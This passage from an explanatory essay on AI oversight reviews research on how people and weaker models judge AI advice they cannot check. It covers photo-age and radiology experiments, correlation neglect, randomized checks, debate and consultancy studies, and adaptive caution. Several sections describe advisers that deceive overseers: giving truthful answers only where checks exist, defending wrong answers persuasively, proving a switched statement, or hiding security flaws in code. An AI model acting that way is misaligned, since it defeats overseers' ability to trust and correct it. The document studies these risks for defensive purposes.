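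Feng and colleagues tested BaRe-Mem by replacing advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. On the harder set of tasks, Qwen3-14B was right 66.5% of the time without advice. When it read the advisers' answers without BaRe-Mem, its accuracy was 69.8% if none had been replaced and 50.6% if the researchers had aimed to make them all misleading. With BaRe-Mem, it consulted its advisers on 90% of questions and scored 76.1% when no answers had been replaced. When the researchers aimed to make them all misleading, it consulted its advisers on 21% of questions and scored 68.6%.

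When the researchers removed the option to ignore every adviser and kept only the reliability ratings, accuracy on the harder tasks eventually fell below what the model achieved alone. Ratings that only compare advisers with one another can't show that all of them are bad.

The drug committee could keep similar scores, with separate ratings for rashes, heart attacks and slow-acting harms, and lower its confidence wherever it had few verified cases. This would help with harder questions, but not against an adviser that answered checkable questions truthfully and the rest falsely, because the scores would come only from verified answers. If an uncheckable question about heart attacks looked just like the checkable ones, the committee would apply the adviser's high rating to it.

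## How do people update on AI advice they cannot check?

Few people calculate a likelihood ratio when they get advice from an AI. In experiments, they sometimes update too little and sometimes too much, and the same group can do both in a single task.

### Guessing ages from photographs

Kovach and colleagues showed each of 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces. Half the people pictured were over 21 and half were under. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could change their estimate. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting what they believed. They got no feedback on whether the AI was right, so, like the drug committee, they could not check its advice.

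Participants gave 60,252 pairs of estimates. On average, they moved 7.0 percentage points towards the AI's answer, but they left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases. 32 participants never changed an estimate.

How far participants moved depended mostly on whether the AI contradicted them. After hearing "over 21", those who had put the probability of being over 21 at 90% or more moved by less than one point, while those who had put it at 10% or less moved by 29 points. Kovach and colleagues estimated that, on average, participants hardly moved after "over 21" if they were already above about 62%, or after "under 21" if they were already below about 31%.

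The researchers knew everyone's true age group, so we can estimate how far the advice should have shifted people's judgments. The AI classified 82.5% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21 as "over 21", which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.75 for being over 21. It classified 70% of those under 21 and 17.5% of those over 21 as "under 21", which gives a likelihood ratio of 4 for being under 21.

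| First estimate of "over 21" | AI's recommendation | Average final estimate | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| about 45% | Over 21 | about 53% | 69% |
| about 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure moved much too little, and people who were nearly certain moved too far. Participants at 62% who heard "over 21" should have moved to about 82%, but they didn't move.

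The last column assumes that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own. The AI and the participants agreed on 62.5% of the faces, but would have agreed on only about 56% if their errors had been unrelated, so the right moves were probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The large moves by people who were nearly certain may also have been more reasonable than they look, because some of those people had good reason to doubt themselves. Participants' first estimates pointed to the correct age group only 61.8% of the time, yet estimates of 96% to 100% were more common than those in any other band of that width.

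Overall, participants relied on the AI too little, and most would have done better by copying it. Their final estimates pointed the right way 66.2% of the time, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time.

### Telling people how accurate the AI was

Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants (188) how accurate the AI was, which the drug committee does not know. They said that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that it recognised 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21, and that it did better than most humans. Accuracy figures also appeared with every recommendation.

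The information made almost no difference. Both groups left their estimates unchanged 78.6% of the time, and their final estimates were about equally accurate. Updating stopped at similar points, at 59% and 30% with the information and 64% and 31% without it. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the other group said 67%.

One explanation is that people already had a roughly correct idea of the AI's overall accuracy, so they learned little from the figure. They may have needed to know its accuracy on faces like the one in front of them, or how often it made the same mistakes as they did. Either way, a developer who gave the drug committee an honest table of error rates couldn't assume that the committee would use it properly.

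### Two rules that fit better than Bayes' rule

Economists often describe imperfect updating with a distorted version of Bayes' rule, in which people give too much or too little weight to the evidence and to their starting point. The version that best fitted these participants was

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^0.51 × (prior odds)^0.78 × 1.15

where the odds are for "over 21" and the last factor is a slight lean towards that answer. With an exponent of 0.51, a likelihood ratio of 2.75 has the effect of one of about 1.7. This accounts for some of the timid updating in the middle. But it can't account for the large moves by people who were nearly certain, because multiplying very small odds by a modest number leaves them small. From 2.5%, this rule predicts a final estimate of 10%, and the actual average was 32%.

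Two rules that don't use a likelihood ratio did better. The first is the contraction rule, which Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, developed for people who don't know how a recommendation was produced. Each recommendation stands for one particular probability, and the person moves part of the way there:

posterior = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × recommended probability

In the best fit for "over 21", participants treated the recommendation as an estimate of 85% and kept a weight (ε) of 0.70 on their own estimate, which takes someone from 2.5% to 27%. Oddly, the rule also implies that someone who starts at 95% and hears "over 21" should drop to 92%.

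Weighted inertial updating, proposed by Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025), avoids this. A recommendation of "more likely over 21" is consistent with any probability from 50% up. People who are already in that range stay put. Anyone below it moves part of the way to the nearest edge, which is 50%:

posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × 50%

With the best-fitting w of 0.44, someone who starts at 2.5% moves to 29%. This rule has one adjustable number, compared with four for the contraction rule and three for distorted Bayes. Yet on data held back for testing, both new rules had an average squared error of 0.0336, against 0.0402 for distorted Bayes. Each also captured about 91% of the predictable variation in people's final estimates, while distorted Bayes captured 42%.

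People differ in ways the averages don't show. Kovach and colleagues sorted participants into two types and found that distorted Bayes described about a third of them better than a version of inertial updating in which each person has their own cut-offs.

### Are these rules a sensible policy?

Kovach and colleagues offer the rules to describe how people behave, but an overseer who doesn't know the likelihoods might wonder whether to adopt one.

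Ke and colleagues give some reasons to depart from Bayes' rule. The rule requires knowing how the adviser's messages depend on the facts, and nobody knows this for a complicated algorithm. The most useful advice may also be unexpected. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that many experts took for a mistake, but the move later changed how people play. Ke and colleagues therefore start from conditions that a reasonable rule might meet. For example, if one person is less confident than another before a recommendation, that person should still be less confident after it. A version of this condition, combined with the requirement that enough independent recommendations eventually persuade a person, leads to the contraction rule.

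The rule has serious drawbacks, though. Suppose a committee starts at 50% and moves 30% of the way towards 85% after each alarm and 30% of the way towards 15% after each all-clear. Ten alarms followed by five all-clears leave it at 27%. If the same five all-clears come first, it ends at 83%, even though the order of independent reports about an unchanging fact shouldn't matter. Ke and colleagues show that the rule can also make beliefs swing back and forth indefinitely, and they prove that no rule meets all of their conditions at once.

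A different problem with inertial updating is that it can respond too little to repeated alarms. A committee that started at 1% and gave each alarm the same weight as the participants did would go to 28% after one alarm, 41% after two and 46% after three, and it would never pass 50%. Three independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, would justify 98.6%.

Under both rules, how improbable a claim was to begin with also has almost no effect on the updated belief. Someone who thought a claim had a one in a million chance of being true would move to 28% under inertial updating simply because an AI called it "more likely". An adviser could exploit this to be believed on any subject. Ke and colleagues assume the adviser is benevolent, so their theory doesn't address that danger.

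An overseer who updates inertially gains no confidence when the AI agrees with an answer they already lean towards. This is correct if the AI has only looked again at evidence the overseer has already seen, a case where a naive use of Bayes' rule would wrongly raise the overseer's confidence. Otherwise, an overseer who can estimate even roughly how often the AI raises false alarms should probably use that estimate.

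### Radiologists and the same X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes without. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

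Seeing the AI's figures moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

To find out why, the researchers looked at 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both with and without the AI. Ideally, a radiologist would give a weight of 1 both to their own reading and to whatever the AI added. These radiologists gave about 0.88 to their own reading and 0.26 to the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI's figure is new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The radiologist should raise the estimate to 71%, but with these weights would raise it to only 35%.

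The second error is that the radiologists updated on the AI's report as if it were independent evidence. They and the AI were looking at the same X-rays, so they had already taken into account much of what it reported. This error is called correlation neglect (Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, signal dependence neglect).

Comparing the AI's estimate with the base rate can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30% based on the same shadow. Because 30% is above the base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition, and with the weights above the radiologist would raise their estimate to 59%. But the AI's lower estimate already takes the shadow into account, so it may well be a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs. Consistent with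 this account, radiologists' estimates rose on average when the AI gave a figure between 20% and 60%, although a correct calculation would have lowered them.

Correlation neglect, which here means treating the AI's information as independent of one's own, can explain why seeing the AI's advice sometimes does harm. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain this by itself, because someone who makes only that mistake still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues identified the readings in which correlation neglect would point the radiologist the wrong way, about 22.5% of them. In those, seeing the AI's figure increased the average error by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, where correlation neglect should still have left the radiologist better off, the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, it rose by 0.032. These gains and losses nearly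 cancel, so the overall effect was close to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do better to give most cases to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than to both together. The AI they studied was a fairly simple image classifier, and they leave open whether the result applies to generative AI, which can discuss its answer.

### How much overlap makes good advice harmful

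*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when correlation neglect makes informative advice worse than no advice. In its model, a person estimates a quantity and then hears the AI's estimate. The person knows how accurate both estimates are but treats them as independent. The important number is λ (lambda), the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

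If λ is below one half, the advice always helps, even though the person counts some evidence twice. If λ is above one half, it helps only when

AI's precision > (2λ − 1) × (precision of the person's prior + precision of the person's own evidence)

Precision is one divided by the variance, and it grows in proportion to the amount of evidence.

Suppose the drug committee wants to estimate how many deaths a drug causes. It has read ten equally informative reports, and its background knowledge is worth another ten. The AI's estimate is the average of three reports, two of which the committee has read, so λ is 2/3. If the committee ignores this overlap, the AI would need more than 6.7 reports' worth of evidence to be useful. With only three, its advice raises the committee's expected squared error by about 2%. If the committee allowed for the overlap, the advice would lower its error by about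 2%. If the AI had instead read nine reports, six of them shared, even a committee that ignored the overlap would gain slightly.

The person in this model gives the AI full weight, while the radiologists gave it about a quarter. The radiologists' two errors partly offset each other, because giving the AI little weight limits how much they can double-count the evidence they share with it. Persuading them to trust the AI more, without also teaching them to allow for this overlap, could make some of their readings worse. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. The drug committee could similarly ask the AI for an analysis that leaves out the published reports the committee has already read.

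### Less detailed and more confident messages

People sometimes decide better when the AI tells them less. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to decide whether to approve real past loan applications. The specialists earned a bonus for each correct decision, which the researchers could judge because they knew which loans had been repaid on time. In some cases the specialists saw no AI advice, in some they saw the AI's exact score, and in others only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%.

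Specialists who learned only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact score.

A vaguer report can lead to a better decision, as the drug committee's case shows. Suppose the AI is well calibrated and already knows everything the committee knows, so the committee should withdraw the drug whenever the AI's figure is above 80%. But the committee gives a weight of only 70% to the AI's figure and the remaining 30% to its own estimate of 50%. If the AI reports 85%, the committee ends up at 74.5% and wrongly keeps the drug. If the AI instead reports only that its figure is above 80%, and that such figures average 95%, the committee ends up at 81.5% and withdraws the drug. The vaguer report groups borderline cases with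 clear ones, which raises the average enough to make up for the committee giving the AI too little weight.

Telling people only whether the AI's score is above a cut-off also sounds more confident than giving the score, because it hides how uncertain a score of 55% is. Messages based on cut-offs of 30% and 70% were just as firm but worked less well than those based on 50%, so firmness alone doesn't explain the benefit. The best cut-off is usually close to the score at which someone who had only that score would act.

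The method suited these specialists because they had no useful information that the AI lacked. A committee with such information would lose more, because it could no longer tell whether its own evidence had to outweigh a figure of 81% or 99%. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a fact-checking study in which simplified AI advice was no better than the full figures.

In the photograph experiment, the AI's advice used the words "more likely" whether its internal probability was 51% or 99%, so participants could not tell these cases apart. When the advice was "over 21", their estimates ended at 62% both for the faces the AI was more confident about and for the rest. The radiologists did see the AI's figures. Its advice made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. Stated confidence can therefore help people if the AI is more accurate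 when it states more confidence.

None of these three experiments varied only how certain the advice sounded, so they can't show how much further the drug committee would move if the AI said "99%" rather than "probably". The apparent source of the advice may not matter much. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed data from a 2022 study and found that people had updated similarly on identical advice whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

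### Why no single correction works

People in these studies often relied on AI advice too little. Participants who were unsure about a face shifted their estimates at most about a third as far as they should have, and radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People also relied on the advice too much in some cases. Those who were nearly certain about a face shifted several times too far, at least by their own stated probabilities, and radiologists moved away from their own better judgments when the AI's predictions were uncertain. In the experiments that Guo and colleagues reviewed, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice.

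The obvious remedies don't solve this. In the photograph experiment, accuracy figures did not change how much people updated. Amin and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Training people to trust AI more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other.

The two drug committees could need opposite corrections for the same alarm. If they updated by the inertial rule, as the photograph participants did, the committee that started at 1% would go to 28% and the one that started at 20% would go to 37%. With a likelihood ratio of 19, they should go to 16% and 83%. The first committee would update too much, and if a good substitute had lowered its break-even probability to 20%, it would withdraw a drug it should keep. The second would update much too little, and with a break-even probability of 80%, it would keep a drug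 it should withdraw.

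## How much can partial checks and debate add?

The drug committee can't verify the alarm, but it may be able to test parts of the AI's work. A test is good evidence if a false claim would probably fail it whatever the AI did. If a true claim always passes and a false one passes with probability at most q, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 1/q. This bound doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, so doubts about the AI don't limit it as they limited the value of a stated 99% confidence.

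### Testing a product without recomputing it

Matrix multiplication has a test of this kind. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a great many steps. If an AI reports that the product of matrices A and B is C, an overseer can use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977:

1. After the AI has committed itself to C, toss a coin for each column of C to get a list t of zeros and ones.
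2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t. If the two answers differ, C is wrong.

For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, each round takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product by the ordinary method takes a billion.

Suppose the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of the correct product are (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. If t is (1, 1), the overseer finds that A(Bt) is (41, 93) but Ct is (41, 94), which reveals the error. If t is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the overseer misses the error.

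A wrong product of any size passes a round with probability at most 1/2. Suppose C has a wrong entry and every coin has landed except the one for that entry's column. Changing this last coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers in that entry's row by exactly the size of the error. The gap can't be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them exposes the error.

A wrong product has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds with fresh coins. If the AI's answer passes, an overseer who gave it only a 1% chance of being right would raise that to at least 91%, because the odds go from 1:99 to at least 1,024:99. One who started at 20% would reach 99.6%. Asking the AI the same question ten times wouldn't have this effect, because it could repeat the same mistake. The overseer also doesn't have to wait for an outcome, as it would with the reserve report. But it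 does have to keep the coins secret until the AI has answered, since an AI that knew them could design a wrong product that passed.

### When a person does the checking

Zhang and colleagues build a review procedure out of such checks. The reviewer first fixes the claim, the maximum number of rounds and δ (delta), the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. In each round the reviewer challenges the AI about a detail and checks the answer. A running score starts at 1, and each pass divides it by the highest chance that a false claim would have passed that check. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and rejects it at the first failure or if the rounds run out. With Freivalds' test and δ at 5%, acceptance takes five passes, because the score doubles each time and has to reach 20. Asking the AI to explain something uses up a round without raising the score.

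The procedure has two guarantees. The reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however cleverly the AI adapts its answers. If the rounds are long enough for the score to reach 1/δ, the reviewer accepts a true claim with at least the probability that the AI answers every challenge adequately and the reviewer does every check correctly. Only the guarantee about true claims needs a cooperative AI, since an AI can always get a true claim rejected by answering badly.

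Because people make mistakes, the guarantees trade off against each other. If the reviewer does each check correctly with probability c, a false claim may pass with probability up to 1 − c(1 − q), because in the worst case every botched check counts as a pass. The bounds below are for ten rounds of Freivalds' test with an AI that always answers adequately.

| Chance of doing each check correctly | True claim passes all ten | False claim passes all ten | Probability after ten passes, from 1% |
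|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | at most 0.10% | at least 91% |
| 99% | at least 90% | at most 0.11% | at least 89% |
| 90% | at least 35% | at most 0.25% | at least 58% |

A reviewer who is right 90% of the time could wrongly reject nearly two-thirds of true claims. If the review were cut to six rounds, the reviewer would accept at least 53% of true claims, but could also accept up to 2.8% of false ones.

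Even when δ is small, an accepted claim can still be probably false if it was unlikely to begin with. If a review accepts 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a claim with a 1% chance of being true before the review has only a 16% chance after being accepted.

Random checks are also weak when an error can be confined to one place. Zhang and colleagues calculate that for a conference schedule with 100 requirements, an organiser who does each random check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passes to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Freivalds' test is efficient because multiplying by a random list gives an error in any position a good chance of showing up.

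Suppose the AI lists 2,000 deaths among patients on the drug, and the drug committee checks 30 random entries against hospital files. If at least 10% of the entries were wrong, the chance that all 30 matched would be at most about 4%. If all 30 do match, the committee has good evidence that the list is mostly accurate, but the AI could still wrongly blame the drug for deaths caused by illness.

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such reviews. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second AI model questioned the first and could accept an answer without running any prescribed check. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 66.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 14.9% of its wrong ones, so acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On a harder set of 513 questions, Haiku accepted 25.0% of correct answers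 and 32.1% of wrong ones, so acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that the answer was wrong. With a stronger pair of models, the ratio on the harder set was about 2. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions, it fooled Haiku in 6.1% of cases, or 9.1% when they also told it to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model.

### One adviser or two

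For most claims, nobody has a check with a known failure rate, so the overseer has to judge arguments instead. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer while a weaker judge questions it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If one model blamed the drug for deaths that illness had caused, its opponent would have an incentive to point this out, and the committee could focus on that dispute.

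The theory behind this hope makes strong assumptions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains that the original debate proposal gave both debaters unlimited computing power, and that a later version without this assumption covers fewer problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. It proves that a weak verifier can check a single model's work on some computations that draw on human judgment or the web. One condition is that a few wrong answers from those sources wouldn't change the result. A drug analysis wouldn't meet this condition if its result depended on one doubtful choice of comparison group.

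### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Early experiments hid a text from the judge to give the debaters an advantage. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge debates between experts who could read the text. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where a single expert argued for the correct answer only half the time. Debate worked better when the experts were more skilled, while consultancy worked worse.

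*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as debaters on reading-comprehension questions. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate, while model judges improved from 48% to 76%. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness made judges better at finding the truth. But more capable consultants, which argue for one answer without an opponent, led judges into more errors when that answer was false, according to a review of this work, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

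Some of these gains came from debaters quoting a text the judge couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate still beat consultancy, but it beat the judge answering alone only on some tasks. They also point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The drug committee's AI chose its own answer, so the comparison with consultancy probably makes debate look more useful than it would be to the committee.

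### Newer results

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these advantages. Their judge saw the whole problem, the first model defended an answer it had chosen, and a critic could agree or disagree. The tasks were programming and logic puzzles with known answers. Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings, reducing the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections.

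Neither was true in the other two pairings. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of sampled correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would explain why earlier results were so mixed. A single criticism also worked as well as a full exchange of rebuttals, so the method requires much less work.

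Human judges bring their own beliefs to a debate. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

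Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

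The model judges in the same study started out far more accurate, and debate helped them less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A committee that delegated the judging to a small, cheap model could therefore do worse with debate than without it.

### Asking two advisers to settle their disagreement

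Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced competitive debate with a joint search for the truth. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right. In each turn, each model identified the point their disagreement depended on, then kept its own answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker model then read the exchange and gave a final answer.

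| What the judge had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Two models resolving their disagreement | 62.1% |

The more accurate model in each pair, answering alone, scored 64.6%. An overseer who knew which model that was would have done slightly better by following its answers and skipping the discussion.

The judge also almost always deferred to the two models. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their joint answer in 605 of 607. The method therefore replaces the judge's evaluation with the models' agreement, which was often wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and say that a dishonest model would undermine either method. Debate did better than disagreement resolution with somewhat stronger judges, perhaps because those judges could follow the arguments.

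### What a win is worth

A verdict is evidence only to the extent that the true side wins more often than the false one. If the true side wins a fraction w of debates, regardless of which side that is, a win has a likelihood ratio of w/(1 − w). Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 88% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 7. A verdict of "harmful" from such judges would raise a committee's estimate of the probability of harm from 20% to 65%. The 57.6% in Carro and colleagues' study gives a ratio of only 1.4, which would raise the estimate to 25%. In that study, verdicts given with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, a ratio of 3, but they made up only 27.6% of all verdicts.

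The ratio changes if one side is easier to argue. Deaths are vivid, so suppose the AI arguing that a drug is harmful wins 90% of debates about harmful drugs and 50% of debates about safe ones. A win then has a ratio of 1.8 and raises the committee's probability of harm from 20% to 31%. A loss is much more informative, with a ratio of 0.2, and lowers that probability from 20% to 5%.

A consultant's persuasiveness is usually weaker evidence. If an AI convinces its audience 90% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. As consultants improve, both figures may approach 100%, which would bring the ratio close to 1. In debate, greater skill on both sides can help the judge because the opponent also gets better at exposing errors. It won't help with errors that neither debater can detect, and two copies of one model probably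 miss many of the same errors.

### When people confirm what the adviser said

A person working with an AI can outscore both the AI and unaided people without catching any of its mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, this person scores 47.5%. If the AI is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, the person can score 72% by answering the familiar questions and copying the AI on the others. If the person knows none of the answers, the score falls to the AI's own 60%.

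In an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model beat both the model and unaided people. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and suggests that the gains may not have come from cross-examining the model. On a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. If cross-examination had produced the gains, people who sent more messages should have done better, although harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. The pattern disappeared on questions about long stories that people had no time to read, where prior knowledge was no use. Prior knowledge and deference to the model therefore probably explain part of the gain on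 the factual test.

In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, along with GPT-4 answers that were right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The groups scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, so neither did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

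Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be correct. A small rise in confidence would have been reasonable. If 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence from 75% to 81%. But if the research would almost never expose an error, finding nothing should barely change confidence. Before it starts reading, the committee should therefore decide what it would expect to find if the drug were safe, and how likely it is to find it.

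### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so the overseer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Unless the program has a bug, a false theorem has practically no chance of passing.

But someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. If no patient took the drug for 20 years without any other illness, an AI could prove that every such patient suffered serious harm, and the statement would be trivially true. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with formal proofs, and a reader likewise has to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one in the text.

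Reviewers must read the proved statement to see whether it matches the claim, and this step can become the weakest part of the check. Suppose a dishonest AI can't prove a false claim, so it proves a similar-looking statement instead, and reviewers miss the switch 5% of the time. If they always accept a proof of the right statement, acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 20. That would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to only 17%, even though the proof has no errors.

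A formal proof could show the drug committee that the AI's estimate follows from the patient records by a stated method, but not that the records are accurate or that the method compares the right patients.

### Acting, refusing or paying for another check

The committee can withdraw the drug, keep it on the market, or pay for another check before deciding. With the earlier stakes of +1 for withdrawing a harmful drug and −4 for withdrawing a safe one, its break-even probability is 80%. Suppose a correct alarm always passes the new check and a false one passes 25% of the time. If p is the probability of harm, a committee that withdraws only after a pass can expect

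p − 4 × (1 − p) × 0.25

The check's value is the difference between this and what the committee could expect without it. If even a pass would leave the probability below 80%, the committee should keep the drug either way, and the check has no value.

| Probability of harm now | Best decision without the check | Probability after a pass | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | keep | 29% | 0 |
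| 71% | keep | 91% | 0.43 |
| 83% | withdraw | 95% | 0.52 |
| 99% | withdraw | 99.7% | 0.03 |

The check is most valuable near the break-even probability, where the committee is most likely to be making the wrong decision. At a probability of 71%, it is worth 0.43, or 43% of the value of removing a harmful drug. At 9%, it is worth nothing, but a check as strong as ten rounds of Freivalds' test would be worth about 0.09, because a pass would justify withdrawal.

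Waiting for a check can also reduce the benefit of acting. If the delay loses 5% of the benefit of removing a harmful drug, a committee that is 99% sure the drug is harmful should withdraw it immediately, but one that is 83% sure should still wait, because the check is still worth about 0.48.

A check's value depends on what share of all false alarms it would catch. Suppose 40% of false alarms come from faulty records and 60% from comparing the wrong patients. A perfect audit of the records would catch only the first kind, so 60% of false alarms would pass. If the committee starts at 71%, a pass would take it barely past 80%, so the audit is worth just 0.03.

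### Adjusting caution after mistakes

An overseer who makes many decisions can learn from experience how cautious to be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a rule for this. An AI suggests several actions and rates each one, and one option is always a safe default. Weaker overseers then score every option. The more an option's scores differ from the default's, in either direction, the larger its penalty. The system picks the option with the highest value of

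AI's rating − λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) is the level of caution. Suppose the AI rates withdrawing a drug at 1, restricting it at 0.6 and leaving it alone, the default, at 0, with penalties of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The system withdraws the drug when λ is 0, restricts it when λ is 1, and leaves it alone when λ is 4.

After each decision, λ rises if harm followed and falls slightly if it didn't:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

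The loss is 1 if a decision leads to harm and 0 if it doesn't, α (alpha) is the rate of harm the overseer will tolerate, and η (eta) sets the size of the steps. If α is 5%, one harmful decision raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss ends up at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as enough caution always forces the default and the default does no harm. The guarantee is weak over the first decisions and tightens with time. If α is still 5%, η is 0.3, and λ starts at 0 and forces the default everywhere once it reaches 3, up to 16% of the first 100 decisions could lead to harm, but at most about 6% of the first 1,000.

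The researchers tested the rule on 300 programming tasks. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal solution, and about half the time they told it to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. They scored the solutions with ten calls to a weaker model. With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed solution in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% when it always chose the thorough one. But it solved only 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for always choosing the minimal solution and 29.0% for always choosing the thorough one, so it lost most of the benefit of the thorough solutions.

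The rule would suit an agency that decides on hundreds of drugs and soon learns which decisions did harm. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average. It also needs a harmless default, but leaving a dangerous drug on the market does harm. The committee has a single alarm and may never learn whether its decision was right, so it would have no losses from which to set λ.
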